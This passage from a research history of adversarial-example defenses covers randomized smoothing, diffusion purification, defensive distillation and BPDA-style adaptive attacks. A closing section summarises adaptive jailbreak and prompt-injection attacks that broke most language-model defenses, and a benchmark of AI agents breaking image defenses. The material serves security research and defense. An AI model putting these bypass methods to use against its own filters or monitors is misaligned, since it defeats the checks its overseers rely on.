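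An average also doesn't show how many images resist a small change. Many later researchers instead limit the change to each pixel value, for example to 8/255, and report the share of images that the classifier still gets right.

### Gaussian noise with a guarantee

Training on noisy images guarantees nothing about adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put in its standard form in 2019, also adds noise when the classifier is in use. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the image, and the most common label becomes the answer. Moving the image slightly barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. If the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, no change with an L2 length below

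$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.3$ and $p=0.99$, the guaranteed distance is about $0.3\times2.33=0.70$. Training on noise is still useful here, because the classifier has to recognize the noisy copies.

The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented. The defender has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that the method needs thousands of samples per image and covers only small L2 changes, although larger changes can also be imperceptible.

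### Image cleaning with diffusion models

Researchers later returned to image cleaning with better generators. DiffPure, from 2022, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from an image in many small steps. The defense first adds noise to drown out the attacker's change, then uses the model to remove the noise. Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases the content of the image. Wang and colleagues list DiffPure and APE-GAN in the same family of defenses.

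The attack that broke APE-GAN can also be tried on DiffPure, but tracing gradients back through dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory. Many early tests used approximations, and their results did not hold up. Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shorter version of the cleaning process. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% under their attack, compared with 74.38% under the older method. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% with full gradients, while *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the original claim as 70.64%.

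DiffPure draws fresh noise each time, so the same adversarial image can fail once and succeed on the next try. Wang, Fu and colleagues found in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this happened with 46.3% of their test images. They argued that an attack should count as successful if any of ten attempts works, as it would for someone trying to get past a login check. Kassis and colleagues also used this rule, after correcting errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks. They also tested a rule more generous to the defender, who cleans the image several times and takes a majority vote.

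| Defense | Earlier accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 45.83% | *ADBM*, full gradients |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues, majority of 10 |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues, worst of 10 |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | Lee and Kim, shortened process |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | 25.78% | Kassis and colleagues, majority of 128 |
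| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | 2.73% | Kassis and colleagues, worst of 128 |

GDMP and MimicDiffusion are also diffusion-based cleaners. The rows are not exactly comparable, because the classifiers and test images differ. The right rule for DiffPure depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. A spam filter usually allows repeated attempts, while a login system may lock the attacker out. An undefended classifier scores about zero at this limit, so 39% is real protection, though far less than 71%.

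MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. To trace how the image affects the output, an attacker needs second-order derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. According to Kassis and colleagues, the designers' attack therefore lacked meaningful gradients, and the 92.67% was measured with a broken attack.

Kassis and colleagues then replaced the limit on each pixel value with a measure of visible similarity. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise hides less well. DiffPure's accuracy never exceeded 3.13%, even with majority voting.

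These defenses may not remove the attacker's change at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes their resistance mainly to randomness, which makes it hard to find a good direction of attack. That would fit the failure of APE-GAN, whose generator has no such randomness. *FlowPure* (2025), which proposes its own cleaning method, reports that none of the methods tested is practically viable against a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

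Cleaning methods that need less computation show the same pattern outside image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes tests on 60 web-shop pages that AI agents read as images. With JPEG compression as the cleaning step, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% when the attacker took the compression into account.

The best recent results for cleaning images come from *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), which repeatedly adjusts the image using a diffusion model at several noise levels. In the main test, which used approximate gradients, the basic two-level version kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fuller attack on 128 images reduced this to 71.09%. A version that also models typical adversarial changes kept 87.50% accuracy under the fuller attack and 90.10% under the smooth-change attack from *DiffBreak*, which reduced a DiffPure variant's accuracy to zero. Wesego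 and Rooshenas ran these tests on their own defense, and used only 64 images for the last one.

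## How testing with adaptive attacks became the norm

Wesego and Rooshenas tested their defense before publishing it, using attacks designed to break that particular defense. Hardly any designers of defenses did this in 2017. Carlini and Wagner asked them to in their note, repeating a request they had made in 2016 after breaking a defense called defensive distillation.

### Defensive distillation

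In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network with softmax at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size. They trained the second network at the same temperature, then set the temperature to 1 to classify new images. On one of their test networks, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%.

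The protection came from a side effect of training at a temperature of 100, which divides every logit by 100 before softmax. The network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. When the temperature drops back to 1, the winning class gets a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in, even if an adversarial example is close by.

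Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by 100 again inside the attack and made two other small changes. The attack then reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the network any harder to fool. (They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, which makes the comparison slightly unfair.)

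Their L2 attack, published a month later, uses logits directly and avoids the problem. Carlini and Wagner reported that it always succeeded against distilled networks, at an average distortion of 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 for ordinary networks. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the 82% increase is larger than any in the 2017 note, but a distortion of 0.60 is still small. They also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relation to the distortion their attack needed, although an older attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

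In 2016, Carlini and Wagner concluded that designers of defenses should find out why an attack fails and ask whether the defense would survive "attacks targeted at that specific defense".

### Ten detectors

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to test ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting adversarial examples, and bypassed all of them. Two of these attacks resemble the ones they later used in the note.

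One method blurred each image before classifying it, which removed 80% of the adversarial examples made without knowledge of the defense. Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer of the network and attacked the two together, which required no more distortion on average. Their later attack on APE-GAN works the same way, with a generator in place of the blur.

Another detector switched off random parts of the network, classified the image many times and rejected it if the answers varied too much. The first adaptive attack made this detector look much stronger than it was. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, again because the attack computed its loss from probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that fooled all of them, much as they later did with MagNet's autoencoders.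 This succeeded 98% of the time. The detector still raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, to 1.1, and they considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

In their guidelines, Carlini and Wagner asked designers to use a strong iterative attack, show that the defense withstands an attacker who knows about it, and test on more than MNIST. They asked designers of detectors to report false alarms as well. They also asked for source code to be released, which the designers of seven of the ten methods they had examined had not done.

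### What the note added

Carlini and Wagner end the note by repeating the earlier advice that researchers should try adaptive white-box attacks before claiming robustness. They add that researchers who claim only grey-box security should test with adversarial examples made on a copy of the defense, because an attacker who lacks the parameters has a better option than transferring examples from an unprotected model.

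Carlini and Wagner had already followed their second recommendation in May, when they trained substitutes for the detectors they attacked, but they had not listed it among their guidelines. MagNet gave them a clear example of what a designer could miss by skipping this step.

### Defenses without usable gradients

The note's clearest technical influence is on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which Carlini and Wagner wrote with Anish Athalye of MIT a few months later. In it, the three consider defenses that pass an image through a cleaning step $g$ and then a classifier $f$. Citing the note, they say that if $g$ is smooth, computing gradients through both parts is often enough to defeat the defense. By then, however, designers were using cleaning steps with no useful gradient.

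Rounding is a simple example. Suppose a defense rounds every brightness to the nearest 0.1. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 changes nothing, since both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the attacker cannot tell which way to go. But the rounded image is close to the original. The attacker can therefore round the image as usual when computing the classifier's answer, and pretend when working backward that the rounding did nothing:

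$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

If the classifier's gradient at the rounded image shows that a brighter pixel would help the attack, the attacker brightens the original pixel. After a few steps, the pixel's value passes 0.55 and the rounded value jumps to 0.6. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more steps. The general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replaces any component without a useful gradient with a smooth approximation, but only on the backward pass. Using the approximation on the forward pass too worked far less well or not at all. For defenses that make random choices, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws.

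Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of these defenses claimed, without a mathematical proof, that they were robust in the white-box setting, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defense. Seven of the defenses relied on making gradients unusable for attacks. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially. The table gives accuracy under attack for some of them. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs, and thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones.

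| Defense | Images | Designers' test | Athalye and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

PixelDefend, which resembles MagNet, uses a generative model to move each image to a nearby one with higher probability under the model. Its designers dismissed an attack on the whole system because gradients through the long cleaning process took a lot of computation and tended to vanish, but BPDA does not need those gradients.

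Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, replaces an MNIST image with the closest one that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. This counts against MagNet's hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, at least if the generator's outputs approximate the manifold well. But the real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly for the closest output, and this happened to make those examples fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

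The two defenses that survived were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one makes its training examples with an iterative attack on the network as it learns. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each value by about 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. Carlini and Wagner had already written in the note that adversarial training raises the required distortion far more than noise training does. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and in 2018 it was difficult to apply to ImageNet. Adding thermometer encoding to it lowered accuracy under attack to the 30% shown in the table, because the network had then trained against a weaker attack.

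Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as "one that is constructed after a defense has been completely specified", so designers who later change the defense need a new attack. Otherwise they are like someone who keeps adjusting a model to the test data.

### From advice to a checklist

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues, including Nicolas Papernot, the lead designer of defensive distillation, turned the advice into a list of steps. They ask designers to give the attack end-to-end access to the defense and to change the loss to suit the defense. They also recommend trying a transfer attack from a substitute model as similar as possible to the defended one, and building examples that fool several such models at once.

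The checklist's advice on transfer attacks resembles the note's second recommendation but has a broader purpose. It says that even a designer who claims white-box robustness should try a transfer attack, because it ought to succeed less often than a white-box attack. If it succeeds more often, the white-box attack is probably getting stuck and missing adversarial examples. The checklist also suggests transferring examples from the undefended model, since attacks on that model run reliably. The note had warned only against assuming that an attacker can do no better than such a transfer.

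Carlini and colleagues cite the note once, in a list of 17 papers that exposed incorrect or incomplete tests, and don't credit it with any particular step. They also withdraw some implied support for oblivious attacks. Carlini and Wagner regretted not making clear that they had used these attacks against the ten detectors only to show how weak some detectors were, and asked researchers not to cite the ten-detector paper in defense of such tests.

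The checklist comes with a warning against following it mechanically, since a useless defense could probably pass every item. It emphasizes releasing code because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them.

### Why an adaptive test can still fail

By 2020 most designers had accepted that defenses should be tested against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The figures come from small sets of papers that researchers had chosen to attack, so they show a trend but don't measure the rate across the whole field. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The designers of twelve replied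 and confirmed the results. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner's work on distillation and on the ten detectors, but not their note on MagNet and two other defenses.

Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense. In one case, a detector added random noise to an image and checked whether the logits changed unusually. Its designers averaged gradients over the noise, as the 2018 work recommends for random defenses, but kept a loss that pushed the classifier's confidence abnormally high, which the detector could still detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the image's logits match those of a natural image from another class. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. This attack cut the rate to 17%, and averaging over the noise as well cut it to zero.

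An attack can also be weak because its loss rewards the wrong thing. Another defense had a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the detector for the classifier's answer approved it. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the classifier now calls a cat a dog, the search might raise the horse detector's score, which doesn't affect whether the image is accepted, while the dog detector continues to reject it. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier into giving that answer, and then raised the score of that class's detector. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They had at first expected this defense to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

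A third group of designers tested their two-part detector with an attack that summed four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term dominated and the rest had little effect, and they also found a nonstandard step in the attack code. Their own attack used no combined loss. It created a high-confidence adversarial example, then moved it in a straight line back towards the original image until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to zero with no detections.

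They therefore advise adding loss terms only when necessary. The note's attack on MagNet adds a term for the detectors, and it probably needed to. MagNet's reconstruction detectors respond to the pixels, so matching the logits of a natural image would not reliably get past them. The added term avoids much of the trouble in the four-term loss because it drops to zero for images that pass the detectors and its weight is set by binary search. A simpler attack might still have needed less distortion.

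The 2020 results also imply that when an attack built on a copy of a defense fails against the original, the failure is weak evidence of robustness. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best of these transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, because two networks with the same design can differ considerably inside. The attack on MagNet succeeded much more often, but the attacker had the real classifier and used copies only of the autoencoders.

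### Language-model defenses

The habit of testing with adaptive attacks did not carry over when researchers turned to large language models. The main threats to these models are jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most people designing defenses tested them against fixed collections of old attacks, or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defense. They judged this worse than the state of research on adversarial examples ten years earlier.

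They tested twelve defenses, which fell into four groups: special instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that depend on information hidden from the attacker. For each defense, they chose from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defenses failed over 90% of the time, although most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero. One defense let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses.

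The defenses that rely on hidden information resemble MagNet. Against one of them, MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design and code.

On a selected set of cases, the human participants together found a successful attack every time, while automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of people broke the defense. Still, Nasr and colleagues advise designers to try breaking their own defenses by hand. They cite the paper on the ten detectors, not the note, as a precedent.

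### Automating the attack

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. They pointed out that AutoAttack, a popular package of standard attacks, had only partly broken two defenses that they broke completely. The argument is convincing for a fixed tool, but less so for an AI agent that can read a defense's code and write a new attack, as human researchers do.

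*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could attack defenses. It included working implementations of 51 published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return the images with changes no larger than a set limit. An attack succeeded if it cut the defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level, which is an easier standard than a complete break.

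The best agent on the published defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and defeated 11 of the 51. The best on the exercises used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and defeated 18 of the 24. Carlini and colleagues had divided the job into four stages, so they could see where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed, of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through it | 22 |
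| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Many failures had more to do with messy code than with security. No model defeated any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. In other cases, the agent had a gradient, but following it did not lead to an adversarial example, a problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described in 2018. The agent never found the remedy.

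Some of the 51 defenses already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training. That probably didn't inflate the results much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely improved its success rate. The agents also had some help, because the people who built the benchmark had planned the four stages. Even so, an agent that defeats 11 published defenses for a few dollars each has automated part of the work that the 2020 paper reserved for people. These results are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because models have improved so much since then.
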